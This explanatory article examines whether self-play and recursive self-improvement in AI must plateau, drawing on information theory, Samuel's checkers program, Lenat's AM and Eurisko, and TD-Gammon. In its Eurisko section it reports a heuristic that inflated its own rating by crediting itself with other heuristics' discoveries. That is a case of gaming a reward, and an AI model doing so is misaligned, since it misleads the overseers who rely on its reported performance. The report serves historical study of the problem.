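# Predictions that self-play and self-improvement must plateau, and how they turned out

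## What a plateau claim says and how to test it

Some machine-learning systems learn partly or wholly from their own output. A game program plays against copies of itself, a language model trains on text that a language model wrote, and an AI system may help write the software that trains its successor. Since the first learning programs of the 1950s, critics have argued that such systems must soon reach a plateau, where more training brings little or no gain, because a machine that has only its own output has nothing further to learn from. If they are right in general, AI systems that work on AI research will not speed up AI progress for long.

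### Four ways of learning from oneself

In *self-play*, copies or earlier versions of a system supply its opponents or its tasks. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, started from random moves and played only against itself. With language models, one copy can write coding exercises that another copy tries to solve.

*Self-distillation* trains a model to reproduce the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. For example, an image classifier labels a million photographs, and a new network of the same design learns only from those labels. If the new network learns them perfectly, it is as good as the old one but no better, so any gain has to come from something besides the copying. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes the same point about any successor that only copies its predecessor.

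*Synthetic data* is training data produced by a model rather than by people or measurement. For example, in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model learns from a fixed collection of documents how to write related new ones, such as a coding tutorial based on a research paper. A model then trains on the old and new documents together. No stronger model acts as teacher. With the same computing budget, this closed up to 60% of the gap to a model with an unlimited supply of fresh text.

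*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems improve the methods that people or machines use to build their successors. For example, a system finds a faster training algorithm, the successor trained with it is a better researcher, and that successor finds the next algorithm. Zenil and colleagues stress that this feedback is second-order, meaning that the system has to get better at the process of improving systems, and that producing more training text does not achieve this by itself.

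None of the four requires a closed loop, meaning one that receives no outside information. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated loop that runs without continuous human supervision, and it allows the loop to include outside checkers and even teacher models. A program that runs its own laboratory experiments would qualify, although every experiment adds outside information. Several of the arguments below apply only to closed loops, but people often apply them to systems that receive outside information.

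### Slower, stopped, or finished for good

"It will plateau" can mean that gains will slow, that they will stop under a fixed recipe, or that they will stop under any recipe. A recipe is one combination of model, learning algorithm, source of tasks and source of feedback. Only the third meaning describes a limit in principle, like perfect play in a game.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, offer a formula that keeps slowing and stopping apart. They trained language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and fitted the share of held-out problems solved, R, to the computing power spent, C:

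R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B = 1, doubling the computing from C_mid raises the share of the gain achieved from 50% to 67%, a second doubling raises it to 80%, and a third to 89%. Someone who looked only at the last two doublings would correctly see a sharp slowdown, but would not know where A lies or whether it can change.

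Changing the training recipe can raise the plateau. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to more precise arithmetic, which removed small mismatches between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes, such as the order in which the model met the problems, mostly altered how fast it approached the ceiling. The fit cannot prove that learning plateaus, because the curve has a ceiling by design, as no model can solve more than 100% of a problem set. But under a fixed recipe, a curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half.

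In two-player games the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. For a player rated D points above the opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should take 76 points from 100 games. A self-play program has reached a plateau on this scale when each new version scores about 50% against the one before. The converse is less safe. In a line of six versions, each rated 200 points above the one before, the five steps ought to add up to 1,000 points, and the sixth version should score 99.7% against the first. That sum assumes that strength stacks up neatly. If version three has merely learned a trick that works on version two, the rating climbs while play against anyone else stays where it was,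 and so games against outside opponents count for more.

### Five arguments for a plateau

**Nothing comes out that was not put in.** Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". The modern form of her remark is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the thing one wants to know, X the data gathered about it, and Y anything computed from X without a further look at W. Then

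I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that trains on its own output round after round. Each model depends on the task only through the model before it, so its information about the task can stay level or fall, never rise. An outside signal S, such as a proof checker, lifts the bound by I(W; S | Z), the information that S carries beyond what the current model Z already holds. The argument thus predicts a plateau at once for a sealed loop, and none so long as the signal has something left to add.

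*Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a geometric argument. In its proof, a model's abilities are combinations of a set of internal features, and self-generated examples can reweight or recombine those features but never add one. This step works if the features stay fixed during training. In neural networks they generally change, so the proof covers only learners with fixed features.

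**The learner gets stuck at a local best.** A program that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help will stop when every small change hurts, even if a very different strategy would be much better. Self-play can also get stuck when two copies settle into strategies that suit each other. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, cite a language model that was meant to set itself coding problems but drifted towards trivial ones, in which the program just returns its input. If this causes a plateau, its level should depend on where the learner started, and restarts, more random exploration or a wider range of opponents should raise it.

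**Errors compound when outputs become inputs.** Each generation inherits the previous one's mistakes and adds some. If each keeps 98% of what its predecessor had right and nothing restores the rest, 36% survives after fifty generations. So if this argument is right, performance should decline rather than plateau. The best-known example is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained on earlier models' text. Li and colleagues describe a smaller example, in which they trained a model on its own earlier verdicts to judge whether replies met a user's unstated wishes. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round and eventually rejected nearly all. Fresh data or a fixed standard should stop the decline.

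**A system cannot improve beyond what it can judge.** To learn from its own attempts, a system has to tell the good ones from the bad. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this ability by the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of a model's answers after the model has filtered them by its own verdicts, minus the average quality before. If 40% of the raw answers are right and 55% of the kept ones are, the gap is 15 points, and a model that trains on the kept answers can gain about that much. With the language models of 2024, the gap shrank to nothing within a few rounds of training, and the smallest models had hardly any gap to begin with. Zenil and colleagues warn that when the same model proposes, solves and marks the problems, a rising score may show only that it agrees with itself more. Unlike its rivals, this argument predicts that systems that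 get their verdicts from game rules or a proof checker should go on improving where systems that mark their own work stall.

**Each gain takes more effort than the last.** Learners and researchers alike find the easy improvements first. This alone predicts a slowdown, and a plateau requires a further premise, such as a fixed budget. In recursive self-improvement, the outcome also depends on how much each gain helps to produce the next. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. If the pile is below a critical size, the disturbance dies away, and if it is above that size, the disturbance grows. Suppose that every improvement leads on average to r further improvements of the same size. The total, counting the first improvement, is then 1 + r + r² + …, which comes to 5 if r is 0.8 and has no limit if r is 1 or more.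 Rising difficulty lowers r and more capable researchers raise it, but the argument alone does not show which effect is larger.

### Go and the first argument

The claim that nothing new can come out is the oldest of the five and the only one with a theorem behind it. If it held in general, the other four would hardly matter. Its early critics thought that a checkers program was already a counterexample. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, rejected the common opinion that machines can have no originality. He pointed out that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, learning programs could beat the person who wrote them. Arthur Samuel, who had written the best known of these programs, disagreed in *Science* a few months later, writing that a machine is no genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced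 in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). The statistician I. J. Good (1962) thought that the related cliché, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, was becoming less convincing now that computers played checkers.

Samuel and Wiener did not really contradict each other. Samuel was writing about will and intention, so he could grant that his program outplayed him and still hold that every move followed from his instructions. Whether that limits a program's skill is a separate question, as Go shows.

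The rules of Go determine perfect play. Anyone who could follow every line of play to its end would know the best move in every position without watching a game. In Shannon's terms, no uncertainty about perfect play remains once the rules are given, so self-play adds zero bits of information about it, no matter how many games are played. The theorem is correct, and so is the argument up to this point.

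By the same measure, though, a person who read the rules this morning already has all the information about perfect play. The inequality sets a ceiling for self-play in Go at perfect play, and gives no reason to expect progress to stop earlier, whether at the level of the programmer, the best human, or anywhere else. Li and colleagues' outside signal doesn't quite make the argument work as a forecast either. The game's results, win or loss, can count as a signal from outside the network. But once the rules can be worked out from the network's weights, those results add no information in Shannon's sense, even though the network may still play like a beginner.

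What the beginner lacks is computation. Turing had seen this in 1950, when he answered Lovelace: people assume that whoever learns a fact learns all its consequences in the same moment, and so they see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the point into mathematics. They measure how much X helps an observer to predict Y when the observer can use only a limited set V of prediction methods:

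I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any method in V can reach. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality returns. With a realistic V it fails. An intercepted message in cipher has, on paper, as much to do with the enemy's plans as the plain text has, but a reader who cannot break the cipher gets almost nothing from it. Deciphering creates usable information although it adds no Shannon information.

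Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take the step from there to self-play. For some data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that runs within the limit and minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to describe the data with its help. The length of the winning program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The second term is what still looks like noise. Their leading puzzle is AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, playing chess. A short program and the rules of the game went in, and out came megabytes of network weights that encode openings, the value of pieces and long-range strategy. For an observer with unlimited time the weights contain nothing new. For anyone else the short program and the result of running it for thousands of processor-hours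 are different things. Nothing in this depends on chess, and it carries over to Go unchanged.

Finzi and colleagues also ran an experiment showing that computation can create structure but doesn't always. A cellular automaton is a row of on-off cells, each of which updates by a fixed rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The three programs are nearly identical and take the same amount of computation to run, but the results differed. The models mastered rule 15 almost immediately, so there was little in it to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, and on rule 54 they kept improving as compute increased.

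Accounting for limited computation removes the proof that self-play must stall, but doesn't prove that it will succeed. A self-play loop may produce noise, as Rule 30 does, or trivia. Finzi and colleagues point out that even learnable structure need not be useful for the task at hand. Liu and colleagues use the same theory to explain why self-play among language models so often levels off after a few rounds. In their account, the problems become too easy or too hard for the current model to learn from. Their remedies, which include larger models and new outside sources of tasks, all change the recipe.

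The first argument still holds for questions whose answers do not follow from anything the system has. Self-play cannot reveal, for example, who won an election held after the training data end. Go and mathematics are at the other extreme, because their rules and axioms already determine the answers. Most practical subjects, such as medicine, fall in between, so a forecast about them depends on how much can still be worked out from existing knowledge and how much requires new measurements.

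### The test for each case

The same questions apply to every case below, from Samuel's program to AI systems that do AI research. Who predicted a plateau, when, at what level, and for which recipe? What happened, and had anyone changed the recipe by then?

The last question determines how to score the result. Suppose a critic says that a certain program will stall, it stalls, and its designers then add search and pass the old mark. The critic was right about the recipe, and would be wrong only if they had said that no program could do it. It is also a mistake to take one stalled program as evidence of a limit in principle. Adding only more training or more games doesn't change the recipe, but a larger network, a new source of opponents or a new judge does. Critics could use this distinction to excuse every failed prediction, so it matters whether they named the recipe beforehand. Li and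 colleagues did, specifying a loop with no outside signal. Samuel named no recipe, level or date in his 1960 sentence, so no result in checkers could have counted for or against it.

It also matters who made the change. In most of the older cases, people made it after studying why the program had stalled. In recursive self-improvement, the machine is also supposed to find the next recipe, so a plateau under any one recipe is little evidence that improvement will stop. Whether better recipes will run out is still an open question.

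## Samuel's checkers program and Lenat's Eurisko

Two early programs that learned from their own activity did stall, and their creators explained why. Arthur Samuel wrote his checkers program in his spare time at IBM in the 1950s. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford a generation later to discover new ideas and new methods of discovery.

### How the checkers program learned

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), estimated that following every line of play to its end would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three moves per nanosecond. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and further when a capture was pending. It scored the positions it reached and then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose the move that was best for itself. The score was a weighted sum:

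score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as mobility or control of the centre. Each w is a weight that the program had to learn. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. He set the weight for piece advantage himself and did not let the program change it.

At first he had one player learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split the program into two players. Alpha changed its formula as it played, and Beta kept the same formula for the whole of a game. Learning went as follows:

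1. After each move, Alpha looks ahead from the current position and compares the result with the score it gave the position one move earlier. Suppose the earlier score was +2 and looking ahead now gives +6.
2. The earlier score was too low, so features that had counted in Alpha's favour gain weight and those that had counted against it lose weight. If looking ahead gives a lower score, the changes go the other way.
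3. The feature with the poorest record receives a mark. After eight marks it goes to the back of the reserve list, and the feature at the front takes its place.
4. If Alpha wins the game, Beta receives a copy of Alpha's formula. If Beta wins, Alpha receives a black mark.
5. After three black marks, the program sets the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero.

The last step frees the program when it gets stuck at a local optimum. Samuel pictured learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks, and he had the program make a large, arbitrary change to leave a lesser peak.

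He also saw a logical difficulty in that the program's only measure of good play was the formula it was trying to improve. He answered that a formula matters less the further ahead the program looks. Suppose Alpha scores a position as level, but every line of play loses a piece within three moves. Even a crude formula registers the loss once the piece has gone. The score from looking ahead is therefore somewhat better than the immediate score, because it also reflects the rules of the game. Training moves the immediate score towards the better one, and the next look ahead then starts from an improved formula. Self-play in Go gains from computation in the same way.

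Samuel pointed out in a footnote that the two scores could also agree because the formula had settled on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed piece advantage prevented this. It also set the direction of improvement, so with its sign reversed the program would have learned to play better and better giveaway checkers.

In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play improved from extremely poor to what observers called better than average, but it lost five of the last seven games. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Samuel decided that new features were becoming dominant on too little evidence, and had the program introduce them a quarter as often. After this and other fixes, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a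 programming error kept Beta from copying Alpha during some of the games.

Samuel thought these tests had reached "the stage of diminishing returns". The obvious next step was for the program to invent its own features, but he knew of no satisfactory way to do it.

### The plateau and the list of features

Eight years later, Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), reported that this kind of learning had been quick but soon approached a plateau. He attributed the plateau to the list of features, which people had written. If two positions have the same value on every feature, the formula gives them the same score, even if one is won and the other lost, however many games the program plays. Samuel admitted that he was not a very good player. The experts he consulted were among the best in the world, but could not put what they knew into words.

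By contrast, an older method in the same program, called rote learning, learned very slowly but kept going. The program stored positions with the scores it had found by looking ahead, and reused them in later games. By 1959 it had stored about 53,000 positions, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many to play the middle game noticeably better.

Five features were clearly too few, but Samuel could barely detect an improvement between 10 and 15, and found none beyond 20. He also suspected that adding the features up was a problem. A weighted sum cannot express, for example, that holding the centre is valuable only to a player whose back row is safe. So he tried what he called signature tables, which sort the features into small groups and keep a separate value for every combination within a group. Further tables then combine the results.

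He compared the two methods on the same 27 features and the same recorded games between masters. For each position he counted the legal moves that the program rated below the master's move (L) and those that it rated equal or higher (H), and computed

C = (L − H) / (L + H).

The weighted sum levelled off after about 50,000 moves at a score of 0.26, which means it rated 63% of the alternatives below the master's move. The tables kept improving until about 175,000 moves and levelled off at 0.48, rating 74% of the alternatives below the master's move.

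So the list of features was only part of the cause, because a better way of combining the same features raised the ceiling a good deal. The tables then reached a plateau of their own. The experiment is limited evidence about self-play because the program was learning from books, and C measures agreement with masters rather than games won. Samuel wrote that a program that invents its own features was as far off as it had seemed in 1959.

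The program did poorly against strong players. In 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four of his games by mail against the program and drew one hurried game across the board. For these games the program used a weighted sum whose weights it had learned from about 150,000 moves in books. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which quotes a 1997 book by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, adds that in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury.

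The public, however, believed that computers had mastered checkers. In 1962 Samuel's program had beaten Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the nation's foremost players. Schaeffer says Nealey's tournament results never justified that description. Analysis with Chinook, a much stronger program that Schaeffer's group built later, showed that the game was a draw until Nealey gave away a king, and that Samuel's program later made a blunder that would have let him draw. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, but the public's belief lasted for decades. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official at a Canadian research funder why it had rejected his checkers proposal, and the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

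Chinook won the man-machine world title in 1994. People had written its features too, but it searched much more deeply than Samuel's program and had a large database of solved endgames. Samuel's plateau was therefore a limit of his particular method, and new features were not the only way past it.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Between his two papers, Samuel argued with Norbert Wiener about originality in machines. Wiener saw the checkers program as a warning that machines could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Because machines worked so fast, he thought, people might understand what one was doing only after it was too late to stop it. In his reply, which Today in Science History reproduces in part, Samuel said that a machine has no intentions except its programmer's and those that follow from them. To think otherwise, he said, was to believe either in magic or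 that the human will is an illusion.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about the program itself than their tone suggests. Wiener granted that its "repertory of factors" might be rigid, and saw the originality in its tactics and in the weights it gave to those factors. Samuel had supplied this repertory and later blamed it for the plateau. In that narrow sense, his maxim that only what was put in comes out was true of his own program.

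Wiener also noticed that the program was clumsy in the endgame, and blamed this on its using one strategy throughout the game. He proposed a separate policy for when few pieces remained. Samuel later divided the game into three phases and then six, each with its own weights, and found that play improved somewhat.

Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called them an "almost paranoid obsession". But by then he thought Wiener had underestimated computers, and he expected them to take over many of the tasks Wiener had believed were beyond them.

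### AM and Eurisko

Lenat tried to automate discovery in mathematics, which, unlike checkers, has no rules that decide whether a program has won. Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that began with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. One heuristic was to look at the extreme cases of an interesting operation. Applied to finding a number's divisors, it leads to numbers with as few divisors as possible, and so to the primes. AM used other heuristics to decide whether a new concept was interesting enough to keep. In this way it rediscovered numbers, primes and the fact that every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes.

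AM then stopped making discoveries. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that AM could open up new fields but could not find powerful new heuristics for working in them. Once it reached number theory, it was still using heuristics that Lenat had written for sets.

The remedy seemed straightforward at the time. If AM could explore sets and numbers, it could explore heuristics as one more field. Eurisko, an early attempt at recursive self-improvement, did this by storing each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so one heuristic could work on another. A typical rule was to make narrower versions of any heuristic that usually wasted time but had occasionally been useful. That rule was also a heuristic, so it could be applied to itself.

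Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships under long, complicated rules. The journalist George Johnson reported that Eurisko's fleet easily won the 1981 tournament in the United States, using principles the program had discovered "with some help from its inventor". Lenat told Johnson he had never played the game by hand. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Eurisko won again the following year, although the organisers had changed the rules to stop it.

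In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat took about 60% of the credit for the tournament win and thought that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The tournament is therefore good evidence for a person and a program working together, but weaker evidence for a program that improves itself. The same paper describes what could go wrong without supervision. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat discovered that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Samuel's fixed measure of piece advantage had guarded against this sort of undeserved high rating, but Eurisko had no equally firm standard.

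### Why changing heuristics was harder than changing mathematics

Lenat and Brown traced both AM's success and its failure to Lisp, the programming language Lenat wrote it in. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program and created new concepts by making small changes to old ones. One concept was a test of whether two lists are equal, which compares them item by item. Removing the comparison of items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Lisp is so close to mathematics that such small changes often produced something meaningful.

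Heuristics had no such close relation to Lisp. They were long pieces of code, and the same small changes almost always made them useless or worse. Lenat therefore designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of slots, such as the conditions under which it applies and the actions it recommends. Small changes to a slot usually made sense again. But the problem remained, because people now had to supply the set of slots. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat called finding suitable representations a serious part of the bottleneck, and said he was trying to get Eurisko to extend its set of slots by itself. He soon turned to Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common knowledge that he had first intended as an aid to Eurisko.

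The forecast that failed here was optimistic. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Haase rebuilt Lenat's methods at MIT in his own program, Cyrano. He came to see such programs as searches that change their own search space, since each new concept changes what the program can try next. On this view, later discoveries can build on new representations only if those representations are modular and consistent with the old ones. This adds a condition to Lenat's diagnosis, because a program that extended its own vocabulary could still fail if the additions did not fit together.

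Lenat and Brown had less evidence for these explanations than Samuel had for his. Samuel changed one part of his system and measured the effect on the same games, whereas Lenat and Brown offered a plausible interpretation of what had happened. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lack of computing power is a rival explanation. According to Lenat's thesis, as quoted in the notes in white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, AM ran on a machine with 256k of core memory, of which the Lisp system alone took up 140k.

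For decades outsiders could hardly test either explanation, because the programs were missing. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (November 2023), White_Flame described finding them in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files by searching for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis when he invited readers to "steal AM". According to the notes seveno4 published with the code in *EURISKO*, Eurisko runs again on a revived version of its original Lisp system. Researchers can therefore give it far more computing time than Lenat had and see whether it still stalls. The result would not fully settle the question, because Lenat's later work on Eurisko at Xerox is probably lost.

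If the authors' explanations are right, both programs exhausted the vocabulary that people had given them. Samuel's program could reweight and exchange features but not invent any. Eurisko could write new heuristics, but only in terms of the slots that Lenat had designed. Changes to the vocabulary came from people. Lenat devised the slots, and Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, came up with the first version of Samuel's tables. In the early 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon learned useful features for itself.

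## Backgammon: TD-Gammon

When Gerald Tesauro of IBM tried self-play on backgammon in the early 1990s, most researchers had given up on the method. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), Pollack and Blair recalled that self-taught programs such as Samuel's had run into "problems of scale" and usually developed eccentric, brittle strategies. Two copies could keep drawing with each other and still play poorly against people and other programs. Pollack and Blair were writing in retrospect and cited no particular critic, level of play or date. Tesauro reported a more definite belief in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992). He said it was widely believed that game programs could play well only with features designed by hand.

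Tesauro himself had low expectations. The existing proofs that his learning method would settle on good predictions covered only linear networks, and he saw a risk that self-play would get stuck in a poor strategy. He trained a network on the whole game mainly as a baseline to compare with more sensible approaches.

### How temporal-difference learning works

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the start. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins, and wins double if the opponent has taken off none. There are 21 different rolls, each allowing about 20 legal moves, so programs of the time could not look far ahead and had to judge positions from the current arrangement of the checkers.

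Tesauro's network estimated the chance P that White would win from a given position. The difficulty in training such a network is that only the end of the game shows whether an estimate was good, and a normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves. *Temporal-difference learning* gets round this by moving each estimate towards the next one:

Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) (∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Δw is the change in one of the network's weights, and ∇P measures how strongly a small increase in that weight raises the estimate. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and λ sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after the next move, and a weight has ∇P = 0.2 in the current position and 0.1 in the one before. If we ignore older positions, the weight changes by 0.1 × 0.10 × (0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.0027.

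On the last move, the actual result, 1 or 0, replaces the next estimate. The network therefore adjusts its estimates for positions near the end toward real results, and its estimates for earlier positions toward those later estimates. The results anchor the estimates, as the fixed piece advantage did in Samuel's similar method.

The network received 198 numbers recording how many checkers each side had on each point and whose turn it was. These fed up to 40 hidden units, each of which computed a weighted sum and squashed it into the range from 0 to 1. The squashing lets a network represent relationships that a weighted sum like Samuel's cannot, such as holding the 7 point being valuable early in the game but a liability late in it. To choose a move, the program rated the position after every legal move and picked the move with the best result for the side to play. It played both sides this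 way from the first game, when its weights were still random and a game could last thousands of moves.

### The result of 1992

Within a few thousand games, the networks learned to hit exposed checkers and protect their own. It took tens of thousands of games for them to learn concepts that depended on the rest of the board. Training the largest network for 200,000 games took two weeks on a workstation.

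For comparison, Tesauro trained identical networks on more than 15,000 positions in which a human expert had marked the best move. Each network then played 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that a good intermediate player would beat about 60% of the time and an expert about 75%. The best self-taught network won 66.2% and the best expert-trained network 59.4%. When the two played each other, the self-taught network won 55% of the games. It also matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had hand-designed features and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. In the Gammontool games, Gammontool played for both sides once they had passed each other and only a race remained. This helped the self-taught network, which was worst at racing. In a Cambridge thesis that August, Boyan (1992) confirmed that the method worked.

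The network had also found its own features, something Samuel had not known how to make a program do. One hidden unit responded to which player was ahead in the race, and another to the chances of a successful attack.

TD-Gammon's estimates of its winning chances were typically wrong by about 10 percentage points, while the best move is often better than the next by less than one. Tesauro gave an example of why this need not matter. If two moves have true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840, a network that rates them 0.719 and 0.621 still picks the right one despite its large errors. A network that rates them 0.842 and 0.843 is much more accurate but picks the wrong one. The positions a player can reach in one move are very similar, so the network's errors on them are also similar and cancel when it compares the moves. A system can therefore learn to choose well even when its estimates are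 poor in absolute terms, which weakens the argument that a system cannot improve beyond what it can judge.

On test positions, the expert-trained networks agreed with the expert more often than the self-taught ones did, but they lost the games. Tesauro attributed this to imitation leading them into complicated positions that the expert could handle and they could not. A self-taught network at least learns to handle the positions its own style produces.

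### Matches against leading players

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the network's input to create TD-Gammon 1.0. The program that went on to challenge the world's best players therefore no longer started from zero knowledge.

In late 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games to three leading players, including the former world champion Bill Robertie. Version 2.0, which had trained for longer and looked a little way ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon. Version 2.1 lost to Robertie by a single point over 40 games. The encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon* reports that this version had trained on 1.5 million games against itself, and that the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by 8 points in 1998. The average loss fell from about a quarter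 of a point per game to less than a tenth, but because dice add luck, such short matches are weak evidence of small differences in skill.

The experts' analysis is better evidence. Kit Woolsey, then among the world's top players, analyzed dozens of the program's games and wrote that its positional judgement was "far better than mine", although he found technical errors in its endgames.

TD-Gammon also changed how people open the game. For about thirty years, experts who rolled 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always "slotted", putting a lone checker on their 5 point, where it could be hit, in the hope of securing that valuable point on the next turn. In *Mastering Backgammon*, Robertie recalls that by the end of the 1970s one could play a whole tournament without seeing the alternative, which is to "split" the two rearmost checkers. In 1992 he published an analysis in which TD-Gammon had played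 out both moves many times with different dice, and splitting did better. A few top players tried it and won, and by 1995 slotting had nearly disappeared from tournaments. The analysis used TD-Gammon's own play to test its preference for splitting, but later analysis mostly supports that preference. NextGammon's *Backgammon Top 15 Opening Rolls* rates splitting as clearly better for 4-1, slightly better for 5-1 and about equal for 2-1.

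### Was backgammon a special case?

After this success, sceptics could no longer claim that self-play never worked, but they could still argue that it worked only in backgammon. Pollack and Blair attributed the success to the game and to the way an opponent improves along with the learner, and they expected the same methods to "clearly fail" in other games of this scale. To test their explanation, they removed temporal-difference learning and kept the self-play.

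Their network had 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all of which started at zero. Training consisted of simple hill-climbing:

1. Add small random changes to the champion's weights to produce a challenger.
2. Let the two play four games in pairs, with each side getting the same dice in turn.
3. If the challenger wins at least three, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

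Later in training, the challenger had to win five games out of six, and then seven out of eight. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best player won about 45%, which they thought made it roughly equal to Tesauro's 1992 networks, although they had no copy of them to play against.

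In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair wrote that they thought backgammon itself helped self-play succeed. A program that learns from itself is both teacher and student, and the student does best when the teacher finds no fault. The two can therefore settle into a "mediocre stable state", in which they draw every game or take turns losing, and neither learns anything more. This state is hard to sustain in backgammon because the game has no draws and the dice keep pushing the players into new positions.

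They argued that dice alone would not be enough. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead tends to grow, whereas in backgammon a lucky roll can turn the game around until late. They took positions from their champion's games and played each one out 200 times. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning mostly stayed between 15% and 85%, so there was still something to learn from nearly every move.

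They also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Networks learned quickly at first against a weak opponent but then slowed, and they started very slowly against a strong one. Self-play did better than either because the opponent was always about as good as the learner.

Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), calling the method interesting in its own right but rejecting the comparison. He still had the 1992 networks and played them against Pubeval. The one with 20 hidden units, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won almost 56% of its games, and the one with 40 hidden units won 60%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and 40–45% was equivalent to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

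Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only what a weighted sum can express, because Pubeval uses weighted sums and a network that could go further ought to have beaten it. He repeated the experiment, reached 41%, and found that the weights were still tiny when progress stopped. At that size, the squashing function in the hidden units has almost no effect, so the network behaves like a weighted sum.

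The re-test settles the narrower question by showing that the game and self-play enabled a very weak method to reach competent play, and that temporal-difference learning accounts for much of the further improvement to the 1992 result. Other methods may also be able to produce that improvement, since *GP-Gammon* (2005) used simulated evolution to produce a program that won 58% of its games against Pubeval.

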